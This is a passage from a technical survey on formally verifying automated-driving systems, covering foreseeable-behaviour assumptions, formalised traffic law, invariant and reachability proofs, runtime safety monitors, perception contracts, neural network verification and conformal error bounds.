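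They reply that regulators should set the parameters, since these determine what any driver may assume about others. The engineering organisation IEEE did part of this task in standard 2846, published in April 2022. The standard covers common situations and lists which aspects of other road users' behaviour a developer must assume limits on in each (IEEE, 2022). For example, the developer must assume a maximum for how hard a vehicle ahead will brake and, among other things, a maximum walking speed and response time for a crossing pedestrian. The standard defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

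IEEE 2846 lists the quantities but does not set their values or a pass mark for a given situation. The values can differ greatly. For pedestrian speed, IEEE's review of research found an average of 1.93 metres per second at one set of crossings, a maximum of 4.6 for people crossing elsewhere, and a maximum of 12.4 for people running. At these speeds, a person 3 metres from the car's path would reach it in 1.6, 0.65 or 0.24 seconds. A car designed for pedestrians moving at the highest speed could hardly drive past an occupied pavement, while one designed for the lowest would be unprepared for a running child.

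IEEE has since published *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024), a guide to choosing and checking the values. It helps developers justify their numbers but still leaves the choice to them. In January 2022, IEEE knew of only two such assumptions in regulations. Germany allowed developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, and a United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems classed any braking by the system above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. Even so, the public can dispute a stated number more easily than an assumption hidden in a learned planner.

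### Vague traffic law

Many traffic laws leave room for judgement. As *SanDRA* (2025) translates it, German law requires a distance that is "generally" large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead "brakes suddenly". To turn this into a formula, an engineer has to decide how hard sudden braking is and when "generally" permits an exception. *SanDRA*'s version assumes that the vehicle ahead can brake harder than the automated car, which is a cautious reading but is not in the law. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that legal duties depend on the situation and differ between jurisdictions.

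Supporters of formal rules reply that vagueness is a reason to formalise the law. Halder and colleagues argue that formalising a rule removes ambiguity and lets a computer check it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that courts already clarify the duty of care case by case. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a set of motorway rules based on German regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court rulings.

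This is a good reply for checking software, but the formula is still one interpretation of the law, and a court may prefer another. Lawyers would also have to understand the formulas to check them. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on whether people can interpret STL specifications, but note that in practice experts write the rules or software derives them from data.

### Correct rules with wrong perception

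A planner can apply a rule only to the situation that perception reports. In Tempe, the ADS at times represented the woman crossing the road as a stationary vehicle in the next lane. An RSS planner with that information would probably have found no danger. A school-bus rule at the top of a rulebook has no effect if perception wrongly reports that the signals are off. *WG*, the web page of the IEEE 2846 working group, puts perception and prediction errors outside the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

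Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately. They aim for no more than one fatality in a billion hours of driving. To achieve this, they propose that at least two independent subsystems should detect every object. If each subsystem fails dangerously once in about 32,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate such a design.

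That figure depends heavily on the subsystems failing independently. If just 1 per cent of one subsystem's failures coincide with a failure of the other, perhaps because fog affects both, joint failures become about 300 times as frequent. The recordings would also come from human drivers, so they would not show how the automated car's own driving changes what its sensors encounter. The proposal describes this effect as minor and correctable, but gives no measurements to support that.

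Temporal logic can specify perception as well as driving. Timed Quality Temporal Logic, one of the logics in the survey by Mehdipour and colleagues, can express a rule such as "if the system is more than 70 per cent confident that an object is a cyclist, it must remain at least 60 per cent confident for the next five images". A similar rule about labels could have flagged the repeated switching in Tempe without needing the object's true label. But it would not detect a consistent mistake, such as labelling a pedestrian as a post in every image.

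### Over-cautious driving

A car that never leaves its garage obeys all five RSS rules, so a specification also has to require progress. Temporal logic can express this with a rule such as "reach the destination within ten minutes", usually ranked below the safety rules. It is harder to decide how much caution is too much. If every vehicle is 5 metres long and travels at 20 metres per second, a lane carries about 1,500 vehicles an hour with gaps of 43.2 metres, but about 1,060 with gaps of 62.6 metres. Human drivers may also keep moving into such long gaps, and each time the automated car would have to slow down to restore its distance.

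Mobileye replies that it designed RSS to prevent over-cautious driving. *Vision Zero* (2019) says the model should enable agile driving, since overly defensive driving would block traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that an automated car can usually respond faster and brake harder than a human driver. With a response time of 0.2 seconds and braking of at least 6 metres per second squared, the required gap in the example falls to 14.4 metres.

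This shows that RSS need not slow traffic, but the shorter gap requires perception to be fast every time and the brakes to deliver 6 metres per second squared on whatever surface the car is driving on. The driver behind also has to react to harder braking. The car may need a longer gap on a wet road, so the parameters have to change with the conditions, and the system has to detect that the road is wet.

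### Traffic rules that computers can check

Researchers have formalised parts of traffic law, including rules for motorways, overtaking and intersections. Much of this work concerns German law. Mehdipour and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed specified only simple safety requirements, such as avoiding collisions or staying in lane, and that few dealt with conflicts between rules. They also found no consensus on how, or how far, automated vehicles should follow complex rules, some of which may rank above others.

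Some projects have connected formal rules to driving software. *μDrive* (2024) tested Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and measured its compliance with traffic laws using robustness values, which are positive when Apollo complies. In two scenarios, Apollo crashed because it did not yield at an intersection. When *μDrive* intervened with user-written rules, Apollo yielded, and its robustness values for the laws on yielding improved significantly. Some values fell slightly but stayed positive. Explicit rules can therefore correct particular failures in simulation, but this result doesn't show that the rules cover everything a driver must do.

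Work in 2026 has concentrated on producing and applying more rules. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* uses language models to derive driving requirements from legal texts for particular situations. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language, and *MakSafe* (2026) offers a framework for specifying road safety rules and checking compliance. Automatic translation could make it practical to cover many more countries, but a mistranslated rule is especially dangerous because every later check relies on it. If a translation of the school-bus law left out the word "remain", a car that stopped for two seconds and then drove past the children would pass the check.

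## Proving that planning and control stay safe

Once a safety rule is written as a formula, engineers can try to prove that the planner and the controller never break it. They first need a model that combines the car's position and speed, which change continuously, with its software's decisions, which happen at separate moments, perhaps ten times a second. Engineers call this kind of model a hybrid system.

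A hybrid system has infinitely many possible runs, so they cannot be checked one at a time. Many proofs instead use an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no decision or movement in the model can make false. If the invariant rules out a collision, the modelled car never collides, however long it drives.

### When a car may accelerate

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, with a free distance d in front of it. Its software chooses a new acceleration at least once every T seconds. The car accelerates by at most A and can always brake by at least b. A suitable invariant is

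v²/(2b) ≤ d,

which means that the car could still stop in time if it braked now.

Braking cannot make this false. If the car brakes at b, its stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the free distance, and if it brakes harder, the stopping distance shrinks faster. The danger comes from accelerating. In the worst case, the car accelerates at A for the full T seconds before it can brake. The room it then needs is the RSS distance to a stationary vehicle, vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b), with T as the response time. Multiplying out the square gives

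v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv).

The software may let the car accelerate only if this total does not exceed d. Otherwise the car must brake by at least b, or stay still if it has already stopped. With this rule, the invariant holds through every decision and every movement between decisions, which completes the proof.

For a car at 10 metres per second with b = 4, A = 2 and T = 0.5, the total is 20.4 metres. The plain stopping distance is 12.5 metres, and the car needs the other 7.9 metres because its software updates its control decision only twice a second. With ten updates a second, the total would fall to 14.0 metres, and with one it would rise to 29.0 metres.

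The rule is stricter than necessary. With 20 metres free, the car has to brake, although it could hold its speed for another half-second and still have 15 metres to stop in. Engineers can relax the rule by replacing A with the acceleration that the software actually requests, though this makes the proof slightly longer.

### From two cars to a whole highway

In moving traffic, the obstacle is another car that may brake at any moment. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved safety for this case with the theorem prover KeYmaera, which checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic and so catches errors in the algebra. In their model, the rear car may accelerate only if the gap exceeds the following distance that RSS also requires, with T as the response time.

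They then extended the proof from two cars to a lane with any number of cars, to a lane that cars can enter and leave, and finally to a highway with any number of lanes. These steps were necessary because manoeuvres that are safe for the cars directly involved can conflict with each other. Suppose two cars move into a lane at the same time, one just ahead of a third car and one just behind it. The third car would have to slow down for the car ahead and speed up for the car behind. The model avoids this by letting a car enter a lane only where it already has a safe distance to the cars in front and behind, so no other car has to make room.

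Delays can also add up along a line of closely spaced cars, because each driver or controller reacts to the car directly ahead. The proof therefore shows that every car keeps a safe distance from all the cars ahead of it, not only from the next one. The proof is also modular, so a developer with a different cruise controller would have to repeat only the proof for two cars.

The theorem applies only to a highway on which every car obeys the verified controller, so it does not cover a human driver who follows too closely or cuts in. The model also assumes straight lanes, accelerations that take effect instantly, and accurate information about the car ahead within the time limit. Loos and colleagues listed sensor errors and curved lanes as future work.

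If cars send each other their positions by radio, a longer time limit makes it more likely that an update arrives in time but reduces the acceleration that is provably safe, according to *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013).

### Alice at the intersection

In 2007, a driverless Ford van called Alice, built by a team led by Caltech, competed in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Alice had completed two rounds, including parking and U-turns. In the third, which required left turns into traffic, it left its planned path, began to stutter in the middle of a busy intersection and almost caused a collision. The organisers disqualified it. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, trace the failure to an interaction between three parts of the van:

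- The path planner produced the path for the van to follow, and produced a new one if the van strayed too far.
- The steering protection limited how quickly the wheels could turn at low speed, so that the steering mechanism would not be damaged.
- The obstacle avoidance layer braked hard if the van came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from its path.

At the intersection, the planner produced a sharp left turn while the van was moving slowly. The steering protection kept the van from turning sharply enough, so it drifted off the path. The obstacle avoidance layer then braked, which slowed the van further. The planner produced a new path with an even sharper turn, and the cycle repeated.

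The team had tested each component against what Mitra and colleagues call "reasonable-sounding but informal assumptions" about the others. The fault had not appeared in more than 300 miles of autonomous test driving or in extensive simulations, because it occurred only when a sharp turn, a low speed and a brake command coincided.

In *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues later modelled the controller and the van as a hybrid system. At regular intervals, the modelled controller measures the van's distance e₁ from the path and the angle e₂ between its heading and the path. It then sets the steering angle to −k₁e₁ − k₂e₂, where k₁ and k₂ are constants, capped at δv in either direction. The limit δv, where v is the van's speed, represents the steering protection.

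This limit explains why braking made things worse. The paper's plotted values include δ = 0.1 and a distance of 3.5 metres between the axles. With these values, the van can steer by up to 0.5 radians at 5 metres per second, and the tightest curve it can follow has a radius of about 6 metres. At 2 metres per second, it can steer by only 0.2 radians, and that radius increases to about 17 metres.

The invariant in the proof limits the van's distance from the path, the steering angle it needs and its speed. The speed must be high enough for the van to steer and low enough for the controller to keep up. To show that the van always stays within these limits, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues examined the boundary of the set of states that satisfy them. When the van is as far from the path as the invariant allows, for example, it must not be heading further away. They only had to check the direction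 of motion at the boundary, so they did not have to solve the equations of motion. A controller that acts periodically must also act again before the van can drift from the middle of the set to its edge, and they derived how short the interval between actions must be.

The theorem guarantees that the van stays within a fixed distance of its path if the planner and the brakes meet certain conditions. Each straight piece of path must be long enough for the turn that follows it, because the van needs room to settle before it can turn sharply. A new path must begin at the van's current position and point in roughly the direction the van is already facing. The brakes may engage only above a certain speed and must release before the van becomes too slow to steer.

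These conditions depend on each other. If the planner is allowed to make sharper turns, braking must be restricted to higher speeds. The team had never calculated this trade-off and had allowed Alice both sharp turns and braking at low speed. In simulation, the van completed a sharp left turn in 9.6 seconds when its path met the conditions. With a path that violated them, it braked, replanned and stuttered for 25.7 seconds, much as it had in the competition.

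The proof covers the controller and the van together, but it only assumes that the planner and the brakes meet certain conditions. It doesn't show that Alice's real planner met them, and staying near the path prevents a collision only if the planner keeps the path far enough from obstacles. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues concluded that an unfortunate choice of parameters had caused the stuttering, not an inherent flaw in the design. That seems generous, because an emergency brake has to be able to stop the van, and a brake that always releases while the van is still above a minimum speed can't. The theorem as stated doesn't cover a van that brakes to a standstill for a pedestrian.

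### Reachable sets

Finding an invariant such as Alice's takes insight into how the system behaves. Reachability analysis replaces some of this insight with calculation. It starts from all the states a vehicle could be in now, calculates the set of states it could reach after a short time, and repeats the calculation from that set. If none of these reachable sets contains a collision, the system is safe for the period covered.

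Suppose an automated car drives at 10 metres per second behind another car in the same lane. Its sensors place the rear of the car ahead 20 metres away, with an error of up to half a metre, and put that car's speed between 8 and 10 metres per second. The car ahead can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 3. The table shows the range of positions its rear could reach, measured from where the front of the automated car is now.

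| Time | Nearest position | Furthest position |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 19.5 m | 20.5 m |
| After 1 second | 23.5 m | 32.0 m |
| After 2 seconds | 23.5 m | 46.5 m |

The nearest position stops changing after one second because the car ahead could have stopped by then. The range grows from 1 metre to 23 metres in two seconds, so a plan that looks safe for one second may be impossible to guarantee as safe for three. An automated car that held its speed would reach 23.5 metres after 2.35 seconds and could hit a stopped car there.

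A full analysis also has to include steering, the width and length of each vehicle, and all the moments between the calculated times. The shapes of the exact sets soon become too complicated to calculate. Mitra and colleagues explain that no algorithm can calculate the exact sets for most models with more than a few changing quantities. Programs therefore enclose each set in a simpler, slightly larger shape, such as a polygon. If the larger shape contains no collision, the exact set contains none either. If it does contain one, this may be a false alarm, and the program can repeat the calculation with smaller shapes. If the system is only barely safe, repeating the calculation may never prove that it is safe.

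Simulations can also help build these sets. Suppose engineers can prove that any two runs that start within half a metre of each other stay within 1 metre for the next five seconds. One simulated run, widened by 1 metre on each side, then covers every run that starts within half a metre of it, and ten such runs can cover 10 metres of starting positions. This turns a finite number of simulations into a proof, but only for a model without random or unknown choices. In 2013, Mitra and colleagues judged fully automatic analysis feasible for linear systems with about a dozen continuous variables. Alice's controller and vehicle were nonlinear and would have been hard to analyse with the tools of the time.

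### Checking each plan on the road

Developers cannot analyse every traffic situation in advance. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, therefore proposes that the car check each plan while it drives, so that it has to analyse only the situation it is in. Engineers call this online verification.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) applies this to "legal safety". A car is legally safe if it never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The method adds a checking layer to an existing planner. In each planning cycle, the layer computes a region that contains everywhere other road users could lawfully go over the next few seconds, and checks that the planned path avoids it. The layer also keeps ready a fallback path to a safe state, such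 as a standstill out of everyone's way.

In the example with the car ahead, the planner might propose to continue at 10 metres per second. The layer could allow this for one second, with braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared as the fallback. The automated car would cover 10 metres in that second and another 12.5 metres while braking. It would stop 22.5 metres from where it began, one metre short of the nearest position that the car ahead could occupy.

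During that second, the car takes new measurements and looks for the next fallback. If it finds one in time, it continues. Otherwise, it follows the fallback it has already checked. The invariant is that the car always has a checked way to reach a safe state. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the planner works, because the layer checks the path itself. A neural network could therefore propose the path.

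*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated online verification on a real car in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. The 2020 method was demonstrated in critical urban situations. A few test drives can show that the calculations work in practice, but the safety guarantee depends on the proof and its assumptions.

Computing time has been a serious obstacle. Pek, a robotics researcher at Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, wrote that existing online methods were too slow for planners that make 20 or more new plans a second, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds for each check. He also wrote that the methods could not guarantee safety indefinitely and that many offered no alternative when a plan failed the check. A fallback that ends in a permanently safe state addresses the last two objections, but it adds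 another path to calculate.

The workload also varies, because a crowded crossing has more road users to enclose than an empty street. Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* starts with coarse sets that are quick to calculate and refines them for as long as time allows. The coarse sets are larger than necessary, so they can produce false warnings but not false assurances. For instance, a first calculation might allow for an oncoming car in either lane, and a later one might confine it to its own. If time runs out early, the automated car may brake unnecessarily, but it will not drive an unchecked path.

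### A simple controller behind a complex one

A developer can also pair a complex planner with a much simpler controller. The complex planner normally drives, but a runtime monitor, which checks the system during driving, hands over to the simple controller if the situation becomes critical. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) similarly distinguishes between a nominal controller for ordinary driving and a safety controller that must prevent collisions.

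The monitor may only need to check the condition for accelerating. When the car approaches an obstacle at 10 metres per second, the monitor compares the free distance with 20.4 metres, and the simple controller brakes if the distance is shorter. Engineers can prove this small program safe even if the planner is a neural network that nobody can analyse, because the proof allows the planner to choose any acceleration up to A whenever there is enough room.

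The takeover also assumes that T, like the RSS response time, covers every delay, including the time needed to switch controllers. If the engineers forgot 0.2 seconds of switching time, the car would need 23.7 metres instead of 20.4 and could hit the obstacle at about 19 km/h.

If ice halves the available braking from 4 to 2 metres per second squared, the monitor will again intervene too late, and the car could hit the obstacle at about 28 km/h. The proof also excludes a takeover in the middle of a lane change, because it covers only motion along a lane. A car that brakes to a standstill while changing lanes may block both of them. The fallback manoeuvre can itself injure someone, as it did when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath.

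A fallback can create a new interaction, as it did in the van Alice. Alice's obstacle avoidance layer was a simple component that overrode a complex one when something seemed to be going wrong. But when this layer slowed the van, it also reduced the van's ability to steer, and the planner responded to the new position with a worse path. A proof of the obstacle avoidance layer alone would not have revealed this, because the model also had to include the steering limit and the planner's response to being overridden.

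Returning control to the planner needs similar care. In the example with the obstacle, returning control cannot cause a collision, because the invariant holds whichever controller is active. But if the monitor returns control as soon as the car has slightly more room than it needs, the planner may accelerate until the monitor has to take over again, and this cycle may repeat many times. The car satisfies the safety formula throughout, but it moves jerkily and may confuse the driver behind. Engineers can reduce this switching by requiring a larger margin for returning control than for taking it. They would still need a separate proof that the car eventually makes progress.

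### From the model to the code

A proof about a model applies to a car only if the car's software behaves like the model. *On Provably Correct Decision-Making for Automated Driving* (Selvaraj, 2020) investigates this problem at the automated-driving company Zenuity. The main case study is the software that manages the stages of an automated lane change. One requirement is that the car must always change lanes to the side it has indicated.

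Selvaraj and his colleagues tried three ways to verify this requirement. One described the software as a state machine, represented the forbidden lane change as a state with no exit, and checked whether the machine could reach it. Another used a model checker. If a model checker finds a forbidden state, it gives the shortest sequence of steps that leads there, which helps engineers find the error. Both methods could express the requirement directly, but they checked a handwritten model, which might differ from the code.

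The third method used SPARK, a programming language with tools for proving properties of the source code itself. For each procedure, a programmer states what must be true when it starts and when it ends. SPARK can automatically rule out errors such as division by zero. But the lane-change requirement described the function as a whole, so the engineers had to break it down into many statements about individual pieces of code. Selvaraj calls this a "requirement gap" and found that it made the method inefficient for this purpose. If the engineers break the requirement down incorrectly, the code can satisfy every statement and still change lanes to the wrong side.

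To avoid writing models by hand, the researchers also used algorithms that run the code with chosen inputs and build a state machine from its responses. The resulting model was closer to the code, but they had to merge some variables to make the task manageable. The lane-change requirement was then hard to express because they could no longer clearly tell which states in the model were unsafe.

A model can also contain a mistake that makes the proof worthless. In the prover KeYmaera X, an engineer can add a test to the model, and the proof then covers only the runs that pass it. Such tests can usefully exclude, for example, cars that brake harder than any real car could. But if an engineer mistakenly places the test "the free distance is at least the stopping distance" after the car has moved, it removes every dangerous run from the model, and the prover correctly accepts the theorem even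 for a controller that always accelerates. Selvaraj developed methods to find subtle modelling errors that allow a faulty design to pass as safe. A simple precaution is to replace the controller with an obviously dangerous one and confirm that the proof fails.

Another approach is to move from the model to the program in stages. *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* describes an abstract model that covers a class of safe cruise controllers, then shows that a more detailed design belongs to this class. Engineers can adjust the details for comfort or fuel economy without losing the safety proof, as long as the design stays within the class. The final design was implemented in Simulink. The implementation also needs evidence of safety, because a program uses rounded numbers and a real processor may occasionally miss the deadline T.

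### Unlawful behaviour and missed objects

Legal safety does not cover accidents that other people cause by breaking traffic rules. Suppose an automated car approaches a junction at 10 metres per second, and a driver on the side road has a stop sign. The lawful reachable set for that driver ends at the stop line, so the automated car may continue. If the driver ignores the sign when the automated car is 8 metres away, and the automated car immediately brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it will still hit the other vehicle at about 22 km/h. Under the method's definition, the automated car did not cause the accident, but its passengers may still be injured.

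Engineers could enlarge the sets to include unlawful behaviour, but a car that allowed for all of it would be as impractical as one that must never collide. A compromise is to assume that each road user behaves lawfully until they break a rule, then drop the assumption for that person. This would help with a driver who is visibly speeding towards the stop line, but not with one who stops and then pulls out at the last moment.

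Like formal traffic rules, these methods depend on the output of the perception system. Reachability analysis can allow for measurement errors only up to a stated limit, which was half a metre in the example with the car ahead. If the sensors overestimated the distance by 2 metres and the car ahead braked as hard as it could, the automated car would follow its checked fallback and still hit the car ahead at about 7 km/h. If perception missed the car ahead, the checking layer would have no set to avoid and would approve a plan to accelerate into that car.

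## Contracts between perception and control

The proofs about planning and control made assumptions about perception, such as a position error of at most half a metre, without proving them. A contract can fill this gap by specifying what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs when those assumptions hold. If perception guarantees everything that control assumes, and control guarantees safety under those assumptions, the two together are safe. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

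A contract also requires both teams to use the same quantity. For example, a planner's limit on delay and the share of images a detector recognises do not form a contract.

### The argument step by step

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second. The acceleration rule from the proof allows it to accelerate only if it has at least 20.4 metres of free distance. But control receives only the distance that perception reports. The two teams therefore agree on a contract that whenever the obstacle is within 100 metres, perception reports it, with a distance no more than 5 per cent above the true one. Control can then accelerate safely if the reported distance is at least 21.4 metres.

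The argument that the car never hits the obstacle has three premises:

- **Start.** The car begins in a safe state, meaning one from which it can still stop in time.
- **Conformance.** In every safe state, and in all the conditions that the contract covers, perception's report is within the agreed limits.
- **Correctness.** In every safe state, if the report is within the limits, control's command leads to another safe state.

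Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a perception contract by the last two. Let R be the set of safe states, x the true state, e the environment (such as the light and weather) and h(x, e) perception's report. Let M(x) be the set of reports that the contract permits in state x, g(y) the command that control gives after report y, and f(x, u) the state that follows from command u. Then

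conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x) for every x in R and every e that the contract covers;

correctness: f(x, g(y)) is in R for every x in R and every y in M(x).

The argument looks circular because perception's guarantee applies only in safe states, and control keeps the car in those states only if the guarantee holds. Perception does depend on the car's state, because a camera may measure a lane well only while the car points roughly along it.

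The order of events resolves the circularity, because each report depends on the current state, which earlier commands have already determined. If the car starts in a safe state, the first report is within the limits, so the first command leads to another safe state, in which the second report is within the limits, and so on. But this induction works only if both subsystems always meet their contracts. After one report outside the limits, the car may leave the safe states, and then neither guarantee applies.

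The definition also treats each report as a function of the current state and environment. Real perception systems often combine several images, so their reports depend on earlier images too. In Tempe, for example, the forecasts depended on a tracking history that the software had discarded. A contract for such a system would have to include the stored history in the state x.

### Why perception resists proof

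Correctness concerns distances, speeds and commands, so engineers can prove it with the same methods they use for any other controller. Conformance is harder to prove because perception works on images. To prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, engineers would need a formula that separates images with a pedestrian from images without one, and nobody has one. A definition such as "an upright shape with two legs" would miss a wheelchair user or a child half hidden by a parked car, and would wrongly include a statue.

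In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) note that nobody can realistically define lane markings by pixel colour, but it is easy to define the output a lane detector should deliver, the car's distance from the centre of the lane. A perception contract therefore limits the difference between the estimated and true distance.

This makes the contract easy to write, but engineers cannot prove conformance by analysing the network alone. They would also need a model of how the street, the light, the weather and the lens produce each image. Researchers have built such models for simple scenes. Mitra and colleagues describe one that represents the surroundings as triangles and calculates the image a camera would record from each position. For scenes with up to 800 triangle edges, the analysis took about an hour. A real street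 also has reflections, moving leaves and people.

### What neural network verification proves

A computer can prove some properties of a network without a definition of "pedestrian". The most common is stability under small changes to the input. Suppose a network labels an image x as "pedestrian". The verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every image x′ for which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

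Testing cannot establish that a perception system meets its contract for every slight variation of an image, because there are too many to test. A greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels has 9,216 pixels. If each can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, the number of possible images has more than 4,000 digits.

The verifier calculates with ranges of values. Suppose one unit of the network computes max(0, 2p − q) from two pixels, with p between 0.4 and 0.6 and q between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output then lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier uses this range to calculate the ranges in the next layer, and repeats this through the last layer. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, the label cannot change.

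These ranges are often wider than necessary. If two units both output p and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the ranges allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the verifier may fail to prove that a stable network is stable. More precise methods track how the units depend on each other, but they take longer.

Verification is harder still when the network is part of a closed loop. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a car in the CARLA simulator that approaches a stopped vehicle from 6 to 8 metres away at about 6 metres per second. A network turns each 96-by-96-pixel image directly into a brake command. The analysis covers two seconds and checks whether the car avoids a collision and ends within 3.5 metres of the other vehicle. The simplest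 range method took 0.13 seconds for each group of starting states and left the safety margin uncertain by 1.96 metres on average. The most precise method reduced the uncertainty to about 0.2 metres but took 149 seconds.

This network has only four layers and about 37,000 parameters. Mitra and colleagues note that perception networks can have billions, which rules out formal verification for most realistic, state-of-the-art networks. Checking the label of one image is a smaller task than following a car through 20 images, so it is possible for larger networks, but it proves less.

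The braking analysis also needed a substitute for the camera, because no formula describes the simulated camera's images. The researchers trained a second network to generate an image from the car's distance and speed. Brake commands, which range from 0 to 1, differed by an average of 0.025 between generated images and the corresponding camera images. The proof applies to the loop with generated images and does not bound this difference.

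Even without these limits on size, proving that a network is stable wouldn't show that the car drives safely. A network that labels every image "empty road" is perfectly stable. A proof about one photograph of a pedestrian covers slightly lighter and darker versions of it, but not a photograph taken after she steps to the left, because the pixels along her outline change by much more than ε. The proof also doesn't show that the original label was correct or that the car will brake. It can rule out label changes caused by slight sensor noise, which is useful if a predictor needs stable labels.

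### Building a perception contract

Researchers usually build perception contracts from data. They collect pairs of true and estimated values, which are easy to obtain in a simulator and more expensive on an instrumented test track. They then look for a set of permitted errors wide enough to contain the errors in the data but narrow enough for the proof of correctness to succeed. According to Mitra and colleagues, some methods always choose a set for which the proof succeeds and fit as much of the data as possible within that limit. The proof is then rigorous, but the detector may sometimes violate the proof's assumption.

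The permitted error can vary with the situation. In the obstacle example, an error of 5 per cent is 5 metres at a distance of 100 metres but about 1 metre at 20 metres. A contract with one limit for all distances would have to allow an error of 5 metres even at short distances, and the car could then accelerate only when the reported distance is at least 25.4 metres, instead of 21.4 metres.

Engineers can also start from the controller and calculate the weakest assumption about perception that keeps the car safe. One method in the survey assumes perception could report anything, then works out which sequences of reports are safe. The perception team can use the result as a requirement, which, unlike average error, can treat overestimates and underestimates differently. In the obstacle example, it would forbid large overestimates of the distance but allow any underestimate, because an obstacle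 that seems too close only makes the car more cautious.

If a detector cannot meet the contract in all conditions, engineers can narrow the range of conditions. They start with a wide range of environments, check conformance and correctness, remove some environments if either check fails, and repeat. Mitra and colleagues report that researchers used this procedure to find the light levels and sun angles in which an automated aircraft landing was safe. For a car, the procedure would tie the ODD to the proof, but the resulting domain could be too small to be useful.

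### Error bounds from sample data

Conformal prediction calculates an error bound that holds with a stated frequency. Suppose a team makes 19 test runs towards an obstacle and records the largest distance error in each. If a twentieth run takes place under the same conditions, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest error of all the runs. The largest error from the first 19 runs therefore bounds the error in the new run with at least 95 per cent probability.

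For N runs and a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For 1,000 runs and a permitted failure rate of 5 per cent, this is the 951st smallest error.

The method suits perception because it needs no model of the network, the camera or the distribution of errors. It requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old runs and the new one would not change their joint probabilities. Separate runs on the same road with the same car might satisfy this, but successive images from a single run generally do not.

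Low failure rates require a lot of data, because N must be at least 1/α − 1. A 95 per cent bound needs 19 runs, a 99.9 per cent bound needs 999, and a bound that fails once in a million runs needs 999,999.

The frequency is also an average over all runs. If one run in ten takes place at night and all the failures happen then, a bound that holds in 95 per cent of runs can fail in half of the night runs.

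### From frames to encounters

Suppose an error bound holds in 99.9 per cent of frames and perception produces 10 frames a second. During a 5-second encounter with a pedestrian, the bound has to hold in all 50 frames. If errors are independent across frames, the probability of this is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95.1 per cent, so the bound fails at least once in about 4.9 per cent of such encounters.

Errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent, because the images are almost the same. Low sun or a dark coat can affect many frames in a row. The table compares three error patterns, each with 0.1 per cent of frames bad. The last column gives the distance a car travels at 10 metres per second during each failure.

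| Pattern of bad frames | Encounters with a failure | Length of each failure | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.9% | Usually 0.1 s | 1 m |
| Ten in a row | About 0.5% | 1 s | 10 m |
| All 50 together | 0.1% | 5 s | 50 m |

Correlation makes failures less frequent but longer. A single bad frame is often harmless, because the controller can rely on the previous frames while the car travels a metre. Ten bad frames in a row are much more dangerous. If errors were independent, such a run would almost never occur, so a team that assumed independence might consider the car safe once it could tolerate nine bad frames in a row. In the second pattern, where errors are correlated, a run of ten occurs in about one encounter in 200.

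One way to allow for any correlation between frames is to add up their individual failure rates. For a bound to hold throughout 50 frames with 95 per cent probability, each frame can have a failure rate of at most 5 per cent divided by 50, or 0.1 per cent. Longer encounters require a lower failure rate per frame and therefore a wider error bound. If the bound becomes too wide, it can no longer be used to prove anything useful about control.

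Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, calibrate on whole runs instead. One test case models a one-tenth-scale racing car driving round a corner between walls. A neural network and a filter use lidar data to estimate the car's distance and direction from its intended path. The dataset contains 4,000 runs of 50 steps at 10 steps a second, so each run is as long as the encounter above.

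They divided the track into regions because most of the large errors occurred near the corner, and a single bound for the whole track would have been too wide elsewhere. For each region, they recorded the largest error in each run, so the result is valid even if the errors within a run are correlated. They used 1,000 runs to choose the regions, 1,000 to calculate the bounds and 2,000 to test them. They then used the bounds to calculate the car's reachable set.

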